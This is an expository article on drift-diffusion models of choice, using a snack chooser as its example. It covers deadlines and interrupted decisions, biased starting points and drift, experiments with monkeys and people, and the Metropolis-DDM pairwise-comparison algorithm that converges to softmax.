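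Her choice probabilities depend on how the finished decisions divide between the snacks. A path and its mirror image take equally long, so the odds of chocolate to nuts are exp(βδ) among the decisions that finish at any given moment. The decision time is therefore independent of which threshold is reached. Srivastava and colleagues give formulas that confirm this, since with an unbiased start the densities of decision times for the two choices differ only by a constant factor.

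The decisions that finish before the deadline, a share 1 − S, thus follow the ordinary logit rule. The remaining share S returns the initial choice. Adding the two gives

P(a) = (1 − S)/(1 + exp(−βδ)) + Sπ.

Guessing evenly is the special case π = 0.5. If she instead chooses by the sign of the evidence, she still picks the better snack more often than the other in unfinished decisions, but less reliably than in finished ones, because unfinished decisions end with less evidence than β.

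The table uses β = 1.442 and δ = 1, for which the logit rule gives 0.809. In the last column, she starts out holding the chocolate only 20 per cent of the time.

| T (s) | Share unfinished | No threshold, sign of evidence | Threshold, then sign | Threshold, then even guess | Threshold, then initial choice (π = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.501 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.608 | 0.413 |
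| 1 | 31.8% | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.711 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.798 |

If she keeps her initial choice, she needs about 0.67 seconds to take the chocolate more than half the time. Changing π from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the chocolate's share by 39 percentage points at 0.5 seconds, but by only one point at three seconds. With many options, choices stopped early likewise mostly follow the initial distribution.

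At three seconds, all three fallback rules give nearly the logit value, while the chooser without a threshold does better, at 0.890, because she keeps using evidence that the others ignore. When the amount of evidence is fixed and each option is equally likely to be better, choosing by the sign of the evidence makes the fewest errors possible, as Bogacz and colleagues explain. A threshold therefore lowers accuracy if the chooser can't leave early after reaching it.

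### Fitting a logit to interrupted choices

Interrupted choices can look roughly logit and still give a badly wrong inverse temperature. Suppose the threshold is β = 1.442, the deadline is 0.5 seconds and the chooser guesses evenly when time runs out. Value differences of 1, 2 and 4 then give log-odds of 0.44, 0.93 and 2.20. A straight line fitted to these points would have a slope near 0.5, about a third of β.

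The points also curve slightly upwards, because the deadline interrupts fewer decisions when the options are far apart in value. Guesses that are equally common at every value difference have the opposite effect. If someone guesses with even odds on 10 per cent of all trials, she chooses the better option at most 95 per cent of the time, so her log-odds level off at 2.94.

If researchers can identify the decisions that finished before the deadline, they can fit a logit to those and discard the rest. Because choice and decision time are independent, the finished decisions have odds of exactly exp(βδ) at every value difference δ. A larger share of close choices is discarded, but this doesn't distort the fit. An experiment that records no choice when someone misses the deadline excludes the unfinished decisions automatically.

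This correction depends on an unbiased start. With a bias, paths tend to reach the nearer threshold sooner, so too many of the decisions made before an early deadline end at that threshold. The correction also fails if the drift varies between trials with the same value difference, because trials with stronger drift are more likely to finish.

The fallback rule people use seems to depend on the task. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* reanalyses an experiment by Rafiei and Rahnev, in which people judged the orientation of a striped patch under five degrees of time pressure. Under high pressure, some people sometimes pressed a button at random as soon as the patch appeared. Responses faster than 300 milliseconds were no better than chance. People made these guesses at the start of a trial rather than at a deadline, but the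 guesses show that people under pressure may ignore partial evidence.

Guesses may be uneven, however. When one response is more likely to be correct or pays better, fast guesses usually favour it, according to *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?* In that study, a warning signal before each stimulus indicated that one response had a 70 per cent chance of being correct. The researchers chose these moderate odds to keep fast guesses rare, because with extreme odds it can be best to respond without looking at the stimulus. A shopper with a strong habit may favour one option when guessing, and then π has to be estimated along with the threshold.

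### Thresholds when someone else sets the time

An experimenter who controls how long people see a stimulus may assume that people use all of it and that a probit therefore applies. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this assumption with two monkeys, which judged the direction of moving dots on more than 100,000 trials. A computer varied how long the dots were shown, from 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, so that the monkeys could not anticipate when the motion would stop. The monkeys couldn't answer until a signal came, either when the motion ended or later.

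If a monkey used all the evidence, the motion strength it needed for a given level of accuracy would fall in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the viewing time. This was approximately true for viewing times up to about 420 milliseconds. Beyond that, longer viewing helped less than the formula predicts.

A threshold would explain the shortfall, since a monkey that has already decided gains nothing from further viewing, but so would a *leak*, a gradual loss of accumulated evidence. Kiani and colleagues found that both models fitted the accuracy data well, although a statistical comparison strongly favoured the threshold. The models differ more clearly in when motion should have the most influence on the choice. A leak predicts that this is late in the stimulus, because the early evidence has faded, while a threshold predicts that it is early, because late motion often arrives after the decision.

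The researchers first examined 1,811 trials that lasted more than 700 milliseconds and had no motion in either direction on average. Random fluctuations in the dots still produced slight motion one way or the other. Early fluctuations predicted the monkeys' choices, and late ones had little effect.

They then added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of motion at a random moment in each of 18,017 trials with one of the monkeys. On trials longer than 700 milliseconds, pulses that began in the first 362 milliseconds shifted the monkey's choices in the direction of the pulse. Later pulses had no detectable effect. The estimated shift was equivalent to 0.2 per cent motion strength for pulses that began between 362 and 563 milliseconds and −0.1 per cent for later ones, each with a standard error of 0.4.

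These results also bear on a less obvious possibility, that evidence stops growing at some limit without the monkey committing itself. Neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast, so Moehlis and colleagues analyse a process in which Z stays between −β and +β but can move away again after touching either limit. After a long time, its density is proportional to exp(δx) between the limits. The odds of finding it above zero are

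(exp(βδ) − 1)/(1 − exp(−βδ)) = exp(βδ).

This is the same logit that a threshold at β would produce, even though an outside deadline ends every decision. Choice frequencies after long viewing therefore can't distinguish commitment at a threshold from a limit on the accumulated evidence. The timing of the evidence can, because the influence of early evidence gradually fades when the total bounces between limits. Late pulses should then matter most, but in the monkey they had no effect.

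Kiani and colleagues found that pulses remained effective for longer when the surrounding motion was weak. This fits a threshold, which weak evidence takes longer to reach. If the monkeys had instead stopped paying attention after a fixed time, a pulse at a given moment should have had the same effect whether the motion was weak or strong.

The recordings from 51 LIP neurons support the same conclusion, though less strongly. On trials with less than 200 milliseconds of motion, the firing rate rose faster before fast responses than before slow ones if the signal to answer came as soon as the motion ended. This difference disappeared when the signal came at least 500 milliseconds later, presumably because the monkeys had already decided. The researchers also estimated when each neuron reached its threshold on single trials. On trials with no net motion and no delay, the correlation between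 this time and the response time was only 0.16, but a single noisy neuron could hardly predict the response time much better.

A threshold could make a fixed viewing time behave like free response. One of the three researchers had earlier taken a different view. Shadlen and Gold (2004) wrote that monkeys appeared to accumulate evidence throughout viewing without loss, though only for as long as it improved performance. Choice data can distinguish the two views if the experiment includes several viewing times. The slope of the choice curve keeps growing with √T if there is no threshold, whereas with a threshold it levels off and the curve approaches a logit with inverse temperature β. A single viewing time is not enough, because the logit and probit curves are too similar to tell apart by shape.

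It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond these monkeys. Fewer than one in ten of the main experiment's stimuli lasted more than 700 milliseconds, so a monkey that stopped early rarely missed much. Kiani and colleagues predict that the brain would wait for later evidence if it were reliably better. They also warn that when viewing times are predictable, subjects may begin accumulating evidence at different moments on different trials. Averaging over those trials could make it look as if the subjects used the whole stimulus.

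The idea of a hidden threshold in tasks with an outside deadline is older than this experiment. Ratcliff introduced "implicit boundaries" for the response-signal procedure in 1988, according to Ohio State University's *Annotated diffusion model papers list*.

*Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* (Teichert, Ferrera and Grinband, 2014) later applied the plain interrogation model to people. Seven participants, including two of the paper's authors, judged one set of moving dots while ignoring a more conspicuous set. They had to answer in time with a regular click, and the dots appeared between 17 and 500 milliseconds before it. The researchers modelled each answer as the sign of the evidence accumulated by the time of the response. They added thresholds only for another version of the task, in which people could answer whenever they liked.

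Leaving out the threshold is easier to defend here than in the monkeys' task. The monkeys' evidence was equally good throughout, and they could not tell how much more would come. The people had the same viewing time, never longer than half a second, for 60 trials in a row. On many trials their early evidence came partly from distractor dots moving the wrong way, so anyone who committed early risked choosing that direction. Teichert and colleagues also trained their participants to press either button at random when they had seen too little to judge, so guessing evenly at the shortest viewing times was part of the instructions.

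## A biased starting point

Even when no deadline interrupts her, our snack chooser may start with net evidence ζ that favours one snack. Biased softmax represents this bias as a constant added to the log-odds. In a diffusion process with a fixed starting point, however, the amount that the bias adds depends on how far apart the options are in value.

### The choice probability

The martingale exp(−δZ) gives the formula again. It now begins at exp(−δζ) instead of 1, so its expected value at the decision is also exp(−δζ). Writing P for P(a), we get

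P exp(−βδ) + (1 − P) exp(βδ) = exp(−δζ),

and solving for P gives

P(a) = (1 − exp(−(ζ + β)δ)) / (1 − exp(−2βδ)).

When the options are equally good, the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is (ζ + β)/(2β). If a chooser with β = 1 likes both snacks equally and starts at ζ = 0.5, three quarters of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one, she takes the chocolate 75 per cent of the time.

Some rearranging separates the evidence from the bias:

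ln(P(a)/P(b)) = βδ + B, where B = ln[sinh((β + ζ)δ/2) / sinh((β − ζ)δ/2)].

The hyperbolic sine, sinh x, is half the difference between exp(x) and exp(−x). If bias only added a constant, B would be the same at every value difference. The table shows B for β = 1 and ζ = 0.5.

| Value difference δ | P(a) | Log-odds | Log-odds without bias | Added by the bias (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.356 | −0.59 | −2 | 1.41 |
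| 0 | 0.750 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.898 | 2.18 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 3.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 6.14 | 4 | 2.14 |

The bias adds almost twice as much to the log-odds at a difference of 4 as it does at zero. When the chocolate is much better, the evidence has to travel β + ζ = 1.5 against the drift for the nuts to be chosen, but when the nuts are much better, it has to travel only β − ζ = 0.5 against the drift for the chocolate to be chosen. The log-odds therefore rise with a slope of about 1.5 where the chocolate is much better and 0.5 where the nuts are much better, and an analyst who saw only one end of the scale would badly misjudge the threshold.

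The problem is small when the options are close in value. B exceeds its value at δ = 0 by approximately βζδ²/6, which is 0.08 at δ = 1 in this example. A logit with an intercept is therefore a good approximation if the value differences in the data are modest.

B is also the same for δ and −δ, so the analyst can remove it by swapping the positions of the options. Suppose the bias favours whatever is on the left of the machine. The chocolate's log-odds are βδ + B when it is on the left and βδ − B when it is on the right, and their average is βδ. Averaging the choices instead of the log-odds does not remove the bias. At δ = 2 the chocolate is chosen 97 per cent of the time on the left and 64 per cent on the right, and pooling those choices gives log-odds of 1.42 instead of 2.

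### An ex ante probability

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restore the softmax form by describing the bias as a probability. They ask what chance of choosing a, before any evidence arrives, would produce the observed choice probability once the evidence βδ is added to its log-odds. They call the answer, π, the *Gibbs transition* of the starting point:

π/(1 − π) = exp(−βδ) × P(a)/P(b).

The log-odds of π are B, so π is above one half exactly when ζ is above zero. In the table's example, π is 0.75, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.90 at value differences of 0, 1, 2 and 4.

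The final probability can differ from π by at most β|δ|/4. This follows from the shape of the logit curve, whose slope is never steeper than 1/4: the two log-odds are βδ apart, so the probabilities are at most a quarter of that apart. With β = 0.2 and δ = 1, accumulating evidence can change her choice frequencies by no more than five percentage points. The bias dominates when the threshold is low or the options are close in value. (When β|δ| is 4 or more, the bound says nothing, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1.)

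So far this is only a definition, because any starting point has a Gibbs transition. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make it a testable claim by requiring π to be the same at every deadline. In their model, the threshold depends on the time allowed, because hurried people settle for less evidence. They argue that if π describes what the chooser brings to the decision, it shouldn't depend on how long she has to think.

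Inverting the definition shows what this demands of the starting point:

tanh(ζδ/2) = (2π − 1) tanh(βδ/2).

For close options, ζ must be a fixed fraction, 2π − 1, of the threshold. Suppose π = 0.75 and δ = 1. With the thresholds from the earlier examples, she must start at 0.64 without time pressure (threshold 1.442) and at 0.41 with it (threshold 0.849). If she started at 0.4 in both cases, π would be 66 per cent without time pressure and 75 per cent with it.

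An ideal observer who uses only prior information would violate this condition. Bogacz and colleagues show that when one stimulus is more common, the best starting point is the same whether decisions run to a threshold or are stopped by a deadline, and it does not depend on β. For the moving dots that go right on 70 per cent of trials, the best starting point is 0.85, which makes π 82 per cent at a threshold of 1.442 and nearly 100 per cent at 0.849. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore seem to overstate what a violation means when they say that the starting point must capture something more than, or different from, memory and first impressions.

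A similar difficulty arises when pairs differ in value difference. To add the same 1.10 to the log-odds for every pair, the chooser with β = 1 would have to start at 0.50, 0.47, 0.40 and 0.26 for value differences of 0, 1, 2 and 4. She would therefore need some idea of the difference before gathering any evidence about it, which is possible for familiar snacks but hardly for stimuli in a random order. A constant bias term in softmax is thus an approximation unless the thresholds and value differences vary little.

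The problem may not arise in some data. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that the estimates in the snack study were compatible with a starting point of zero.

### Bias in the drift

A habit might also affect how she weighs impressions, so that good memories of chocolate count for more than they should. If this adds κ to the drift, the log-odds become β(δ + κ). Unlike a fixed starting point, a biased drift produces an exact logit with a constant intercept, βκ. But the intercept grows with the threshold, so this bias also fails the consistency condition, unless we treat κ as part of how much she values chocolate.

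Raising the threshold reduces the advantage the nuts need to offset a biased starting point, but not the advantage they need to offset a biased drift. With a threshold of β = 1 and a starting-point bias of ζ = 0.5, the nuts must be better by 1.22 for her to choose them half the time. Doubling the threshold reduces this to 0.26. With a drift bias of κ = 1.22, the nuts must be better by 1.22 at either threshold.

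A biased starting point and a biased drift also predict different choices at a fixed threshold, if we sort the choices by decision time. Suppose two snacks are equally good, with β = 1 and ζ = 0.5. With a biased starting point, the chocolate wins 98 per cent of the decisions that end at 0.1 seconds, 72 per cent at 0.25 seconds and 53 per cent at 0.5 seconds, because by then the noise has largely erased the effect of the starting point. The slowest decisions follow the unbiased logit rule, with log-odds of βδ. A drift bias that produces the same overall share for the chocolate, 75 per cent, produces that share at every decision time.

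Dekel and Sagi found the fading pattern in visual tasks involving learned expectations about which stimulus would appear and two illusions in which tilted lines make other lines seem tilted. All these biases were much weaker in slow responses than in fast ones. They attribute this to noise accumulating after a biased start. On this account, a single mental process could produce a strong bias in fast choices and none in slow ones. *Dynamics of base-rate neglect* describes a more extreme result from a perceptual task with controlled stimulus durations. People used the prior probabilities only when the evidence was limited, and otherwise ignored them entirely, even where using them would have improved accuracy.

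### Social choices under time pressure

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, applied the idea to a dispute about whether people are intuitively selfish or generous. Each of 102 participants made 200 choices about dividing money with an anonymous partner. For example, they chose between 95 for themselves and 18 for the partner, or 85 and 21. In one block of 50 choices they had to answer within two seconds, in another they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering, and in the other two they had no time restrictions.

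The researchers measured generosity as the weight a person puts on reducing inequality when she is ahead. In the example above, a weight of 0.77 makes the two options equally attractive. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous (p = 0.024) and selfish people more selfish (p = 0.041). Under delay, selfish people became less selfish (p = 0.004), while the decline in generosity among generous people was not significant (p = 0.167).

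With an unbiased starting point, lower thresholds would have moved everyone's choices towards fifty-fifty. Chen and Krajbich therefore split the participants by whether they were more selfish under pressure or under delay, and fitted the model to the choices they made without time restrictions. On a scale from 0 (the generous threshold) to 1 (the selfish threshold), the starting point in the group fits was 0.547 for the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure and 0.403 for the 46 who were more generous. The starting point equals the predicted share of selfish choices when the drift is zero, so these biases are modest. The bias was in the predicted direction for 40 of the 56 and 30 of the 46.

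This is good evidence for a biased start, partly because the starting points were estimated from different trials than the effects they predicted. The individual fits also allowed for a constant bias in the drift, but only the starting point significantly predicted whether pressure made a person more generous (p = 0.006). The evidence about delay is weaker because, as Chen and Krajbich acknowledge, people probably decided well before the ten seconds were up, so their real decision times are unknown. Chen and Krajbich also left the pressured choices out of the fits because the time limit distorts response times, so they did not measure how far the thresholds fell.

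Their simulations assume that the starting point stays fixed as the threshold falls. In one version, it lies 0.25 from the midpoint while the distance from the midpoint to each threshold shrinks from 1 to 0.5. In a game with zero drift, this raises the favoured option's share from 62.5 to 75 per cent, whereas a constant π would keep it at 62.5 per cent. The inequality weight works as an indifference point, and under both assumptions a lower threshold moves that point further in the direction of the bias. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which assumption is right.

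Choices in which value and bias favour the same option would be more informative. As the threshold is lowered, that option's share can only fall if π is constant, but it first falls and then rises if the starting point is fixed. With a fixed starting point of ζ = 0.25 and δ = 1, the share is 91 per cent at a threshold of 2, 81 per cent at 0.7 and 94 per cent at 0.3. Time pressure therefore doesn't always amplify a bias, even when the starting point is fixed.

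If the goal is only to predict choices, a biased diffusion model may improve little on a logit. Chen and Krajbich fitted several models to half of the unrestricted games and predicted the other half. For the people whom pressure made more generous, the summed prediction error over 50 games was 3.45 with the biased diffusion model and 3.76 with a logit. For the others, the logit did slightly better, with an error of 3.08 compared with 3.15 for the diffusion model. Their logit included an intercept, which can absorb most of a modest starting-point bias.

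### Prior probability and elapsed time

Perceptual experiments can induce a bias of known size by making one answer correct more often. Bogacz and colleagues compared the best starting point, which is proportional to the logarithm of the prior odds, with one proposed by Link that is half as far from zero. In data from three experiments, the estimated starting points were closer to the best one, but the difference was significant in only one experiment (p = 0.04).

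This solution assumes that every stimulus is equally difficult. When difficulty varies unpredictably, the same net evidence is less reliable if it took longer to accumulate. Suppose the drift is equally likely to have strength 0.5 or 4, and Z = 1 in favour of rightward motion. After a quarter of a second, this evidence gives odds of 4.9 to 1 for rightward motion. After two seconds it gives only 1.7 to 1, because a strong stimulus would almost certainly have pushed Z much further by then. An observer who knows that leftward motion is four times as common should answer "right" in the first case and "left" in the second. In effect, the prior should gain weight as the decision goes on, but a biased starting point gives it the same weight throughout.

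Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011), in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, tested this with two people and four monkeys, who judged the direction of moving dots and answered whenever they were ready. The strength of the motion varied randomly from trial to trial. In some blocks both directions were equally likely, and in others one direction was correct 80 per cent of the time. The researchers added a bias to Z equal to a fraction of the threshold. That fraction is the log-odds of the prior divided by the log-odds that a decision ending at that moment is correct. If such decisions are 95 per cent accurate, an 80:20 prior gives a bias of 47 per cent of the threshold. If accuracy falls to 85 per cent for later decisions, the bias rises to 80 per cent.

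In all six subjects, this growing bias fitted the choices and response times much better than a fixed starting point did, with the same number of free parameters. It still fitted better when the thresholds in both models could move closer together over time.

When the two people did the task at a faster pace, the effect of the prior, measured as the motion strength that would shift choices by the same amount, rose from 5.1 to 10.8 per cent for one person and from 4.1 to 8.3 per cent for the other. A constant drift bias would have left these figures unchanged, but a fixed starting point also predicts an increase, so the evidence for a growing bias comes mainly from the fits. Hanks and colleagues also predicted the biased fast trials reasonably well (R² of 0.80 and 0.78) from the slow condition and the fast trials with equal priors, which further supports a growing bias.

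Recordings from 52 LIP neurons in two of the monkeys showed both kinds of bias. When the prior favoured a neuron's target, its firing rate had about 9 per cent less far to climb during the decision, as with a shifted starting point. The firing rate also climbed faster, mainly when the motion was weak and decisions were slow. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, combined brain recordings from the scalp with a drift-diffusion model and also found that the prior affected the rate of accumulation, but not the baseline.

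Researchers disagree about whether shifting the starting point is enough when difficulty varies. Bogacz and colleagues report that the best strategy is then to adjust the drift as well. But *Dynamics of decision-making*, an overview of research on evidence accumulation, describes an analysis by van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues in which a biased starting point was optimal whether or not difficulty varied. Observers did not fully follow that strategy. There is less dispute about stimuli of a single strength. Hanks and colleagues regard a fixed starting point as correct in that case, and cite a 2009 experiment by Simen and colleagues that supports this view.

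## Many options, compared two at a time

A chooser facing eight snacks in a vending machine could hold one in mind, compare it with another, keep the winner and repeat until time runs out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues formalize this procedure as the *Metropolis-DDM algorithm*, in which each comparison is a drift-diffusion process with threshold β. If the comparisons are unbiased, her choice probabilities approach softmax as she completes more of them, and β is again the inverse temperature.

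### The procedure

The snack she currently holds is the *incumbent*, and the one she compares with it next is the *proposal*. Given a menu and a deadline t, she does the following:

1. She sets her threshold β to suit the time available.
2. She draws a first incumbent from the *initial distribution* μ. This could be whichever snack she happens to look at first.
3. She draws a proposal. If b is the incumbent, she proposes a with probability Q(a|b).
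4. She compares the two. The net evidence starts at zero, and the comparison ends when it reaches +β or −β.
5. The winner becomes the incumbent, and she returns to step 3.
6. When the deadline arrives, she abandons the comparison in progress and takes the incumbent.

A rejected snack stays on the menu, so she may come back to it. In the simpler procedure called *standard revision*, she permanently drops the loser of each comparison, so she needs seven comparisons to choose from eight snacks. If comparisons were instant and never wrong, standard revision would always find the best snack.

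With two snacks, every comparison involves the same pair, so one finished comparison is enough for the logit rule, and the earlier formula for interrupted choices still holds. With three or more snacks, a single comparison leaves out at least one of them, so more than one is needed.

### Detailed balance

Let P(a,b) be the probability that a wins a comparison with b. For an unbiased start,

P(a,b) = exp(βv(a)) / (exp(βv(a)) + exp(βv(b))).

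The probability that a replaces b in the next comparison is Q(a|b)P(a,b), since she must first propose a and then prefer it. Now imagine a large crowd of identical choosers, of whom a share m(b) hold b. In the next comparison, a share m(b)Q(a|b)P(a,b) of the crowd switches from b to a, and a share m(a)Q(b|a)P(b,a) switches from a to b. If the two flows are equal for every pair, the shares stay as they are. This condition is called *detailed balance*:

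m(b) Q(a|b) P(a,b) = m(a) Q(b|a) P(b,a).

Suppose that proposals are symmetric, so that Q(a|b) = Q(b|a). Then Q cancels, and so does the denominator that P(a,b) and P(b,a) share, which leaves

m(a)/m(b) = exp(β(v(a) − v(b))).

Only one set of shares has these ratios and adds up to one:

m(a, A) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(x)).

Softmax is therefore a *stationary distribution* of the procedure. If some chain of proposals leads from each snack to every other, the shares also converge to softmax from any starting point. They can't cycle indefinitely, as they can in some random processes, because every incumbent has some chance of surviving a comparison.

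Metropolis and colleagues devised this kind of random search in 1953 to calculate how particles arrange themselves at equilibrium. Their rule always accepted an improvement. In 1965 Barker, who was simulating plasmas, instead accepted proposals with logit probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out in their 2021 working paper that an unbiased drift-diffusion process has exactly Barker's acceptance probabilities, so his result that repeated comparisons lead to softmax also applies there. In Barker's version, value is negative energy and β is a physical inverse temperature.

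### Three snacks

Suppose an apple, nuts and chocolate have values 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The chooser starts with the apple and is equally likely to compare it with the nuts, which win with probability 0.731, or with the chocolate, which wins with probability 0.881. After one comparison, she holds the nuts with probability 0.366, the chocolate with probability 0.440 and the apple with probability 0.194. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table. The last column is for a chooser who starts with the chocolate.

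| Completed comparisons | Apple | Nuts | Chocolate | Chocolate, if she starts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.366 | 0.440 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.313 | 0.574 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.250 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Limit | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

The choice probabilities converge to the softmax distribution. After five comparisons, which take a little over two seconds on average, every probability is within one percentage point of its softmax value.

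The last column shows that a chooser who starts with the best snack, the chocolate, does worse the longer she thinks. Each comparison has a fixed error rate, so more comparisons give the chocolate more chances to lose. In the limit, about 67 in every 100 such choosers hold the chocolate. That share stays steady because in the next comparison about 13 of them give it up and about 13 of the other 33 take it.

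She discards the evidence when each comparison ends, so extra time doesn't make her certain. She has to raise the threshold to become more accurate. With β = 3, the chocolate's softmax probability is 95 per cent, but a comparison between two equally good snacks then takes 4.5 seconds on average.

Permanently eliminating options works slightly better in this example, although Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue against it when comparisons can be wrong. If she compares two snacks picked at random and then compares the winner with the third, she chooses the chocolate 68.6 per cent of the time. She does this with two comparisons, and the Metropolis-DDM algorithm chooses the chocolate less often even with unlimited time. Elimination doesn't produce softmax, however. The nuts win 23.9 per cent of the time and the apple 7.5 per cent, so the log-odds are 1.05 for chocolate over nuts and 1.17 for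 nuts over apple, although the value difference is 1 in both cases.

### How she picks proposals

The proof requires proposals to be symmetric, but they don't have to be equally likely. The working paper gives the example of a chooser who tends to propose snacks close to the incumbent in the machine. The probability of a proposal is proportional to 1/d^ρ, where d is the distance between the two snacks and ρ measures her reluctance to look farther away. Distance is the same in both directions, so these proposals are symmetric as long as the constant of proportionality is the same for every pair.

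That last requirement is easy to violate. Suppose the three snacks stand in a row with the nuts in the middle, and she always proposes a neighbour of the incumbent. When she holds the apple or the chocolate, she always proposes the nuts, but when she holds the nuts, she proposes each of the others only half the time. Q therefore no longer cancels in the detailed balance equation, and the nuts get twice the weight that softmax gives them. The limiting probabilities become 0.07 for the apple, 0.39 for the nuts and 0.53 for the chocolate. She could restore the symmetry by proposing nothing half the time when she holds a snack at either end of the row, but there is no obvious reason to do so.

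In the published version, the chooser proposes option a with a probability inversely proportional to the average time she would need to compare it with the incumbent. She therefore makes close comparisons less often, because they take a long time, often go wrong and have little at stake. But to follow this rule, she must have some idea of how far apart two snacks are in value before she compares them. That may be reasonable for snacks she buys every week, but less so for unfamiliar ones.

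If proposals are symmetric, how she draws them affects how quickly her choice probabilities approach their limit, but not the limit itself. Someone who mostly compares chocolate bars with each other, and only occasionally with nuts, needs many more comparisons before her starting point stops mattering.

### Threshold and deadline

If the threshold is high for the time available, she may not finish even one comparison. In that case she takes her first incumbent, and her choices follow μ. With β = 1 and a deadline of 0.1 seconds, the chooser who starts with the apple ends up choosing it about 95 per cent of the time. If the threshold is low, she finishes many comparisons, μ hardly matters and softmax is a good approximation.

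The 2021 working paper distinguishes these two regimes by whether β is large or small relative to t. The comparison should be between β² and t, because comparing two equally good snacks takes β²/2 on average. With β = 10 and a deadline of 100 seconds, β is small relative to t, but one such comparison takes 50 seconds on average, half the available time.

The published version replaces this rule with a lower bound of 2t/β² − 1 on the average number of comparisons she completes. The completed comparisons and the one the deadline interrupts would together last longer than t if she could finish the last one. No pair takes more than β²/2 on average, so if she completes n comparisons on average, (n + 1)β²/2 must exceed t, and rearranging gives the bound. With β = 1 and three seconds, she completes at least five on average.

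The chooser sets her threshold to suit the deadline, so longer deadlines guarantee convergence to softmax only if β grows more slowly than √t. If she doubles her threshold whenever her time quadruples, each close comparison also takes four times as long, and the bound does not change.

The average number of comparisons can be a little misleading. The distance from softmax shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each comparison, so the times she completes only one or two contribute far more to the remaining error than the times she completes twenty. A high average therefore means her choice probabilities are close to softmax only if very low counts are rare. The limit also depends on whether she stops at a fixed time or after a fixed number of comparisons, as the next section explains.

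### Four simulations

The softmax result assumes many comparisons, but people choose snacks in seconds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore simulated the procedure with thresholds derived from the snack study, 0.849 for a 4-second deadline and 1.442 for a 12-second deadline. One menu had eight snacks with values from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1. The other had four pairs of equally good snacks, with values of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. They ran each combination of menu and deadline 10,000 times, with every snack equally likely to be the first incumbent.

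| Menu | Deadline | Guaranteed average number of comparisons | Average in the simulation | Softmax probability of the best snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different values | 4 s | 10.1 | 18 | 0.57 |
| Four equal pairs | 4 s | 10.1 | 12 | 0.30 for each of two |
| Eight different values | 12 s | 10.5 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Four equal pairs | 12 s | 10.5 | 19 | 0.38 for each of two |

In all four cases, the plotted choice frequencies were indistinguishable from softmax. The menu of equal pairs allowed fewer comparisons because its values were closer together, so comparisons took longer. The researchers say other initial distributions would lead to similar results.

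The guaranteed minimums are nearly the same for the two deadlines because the time triples while the square of the threshold rises by a factor of 2.9, so β grows almost as fast as √t. If people kept raising their thresholds at this rate, longer deadlines would barely raise the guaranteed minimum. The simulated averages still rise because most comparisons are between snacks that differ clearly in value, and the duration of these comparisons grows roughly with β instead of β².

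The simulations show that the procedure can converge within seconds, but not that people use it. The thresholds come from choices between two snacks without a deadline, not from choices among eight snacks in 4 or 12 seconds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that the algorithm still needs experimental tests and that the idea that choices among many options consist of pairwise comparisons is an open challenge.

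The simulated chooser is also implausibly quick. It makes eighteen comparisons in four seconds, or one every 0.22 seconds, and spends all of that time accumulating evidence. A person has to find the next snack and take it in. Nondecision time in the snack study was roughly 0.35 seconds per choice. If all of that recurred with every comparison, a person could make about seven comparisons in four seconds. With equally likely proposals on the menu of eight different values, seven comparisons give the best snack a probability of 0.49, compared with the softmax value of 0.57. Eighteen comparisons bring it within one percentage point of the softmax value.

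This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Part of nondecision time is spent making the response, which the chooser does only once. The students' real thresholds were also probably about half the values used here, which would make comparisons faster and bring the softmax probabilities closer to the uniform starting point. Even so, any application of the result to fast choices should include the time spent looking at the options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow for such a delay once per decision, but not once per comparison.

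### When comparisons are biased

So far each comparison has started at zero. If some start in favour of one snack, the procedure may or may not still lead to softmax. The test concerns cycles of three options. For any a, b and c, the probabilities must satisfy

P(b,a) P(c,b) P(a,c) = P(c,a) P(b,c) P(a,b).

The left side is the probability that, in three independent comparisons, b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. The right side is the probability of the same circle in the opposite direction. Noise alone sometimes produces such circles, but it should produce them equally often in both directions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this equality *stochastic transitivity*, and probability theorists call it Kolmogorov's criterion.

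Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020), in *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes*, prove that the condition is equivalent to detailed balance when proposals are symmetric and any option can follow any other. The proof uses one option, c, as a reference and assigns every other option a weight equal to its odds of beating c. Under the condition, the odds of a beating b are the ratio of their weights, and shares proportional to these weights balance the flow between every pair. Conversely, if the flows balance, the odds around any triangle multiply to one, which is the condition itself. When the condition holds, an analyst who has measured how often each snack beats the chocolate can therefore work out the limiting probabilities for the whole menu.

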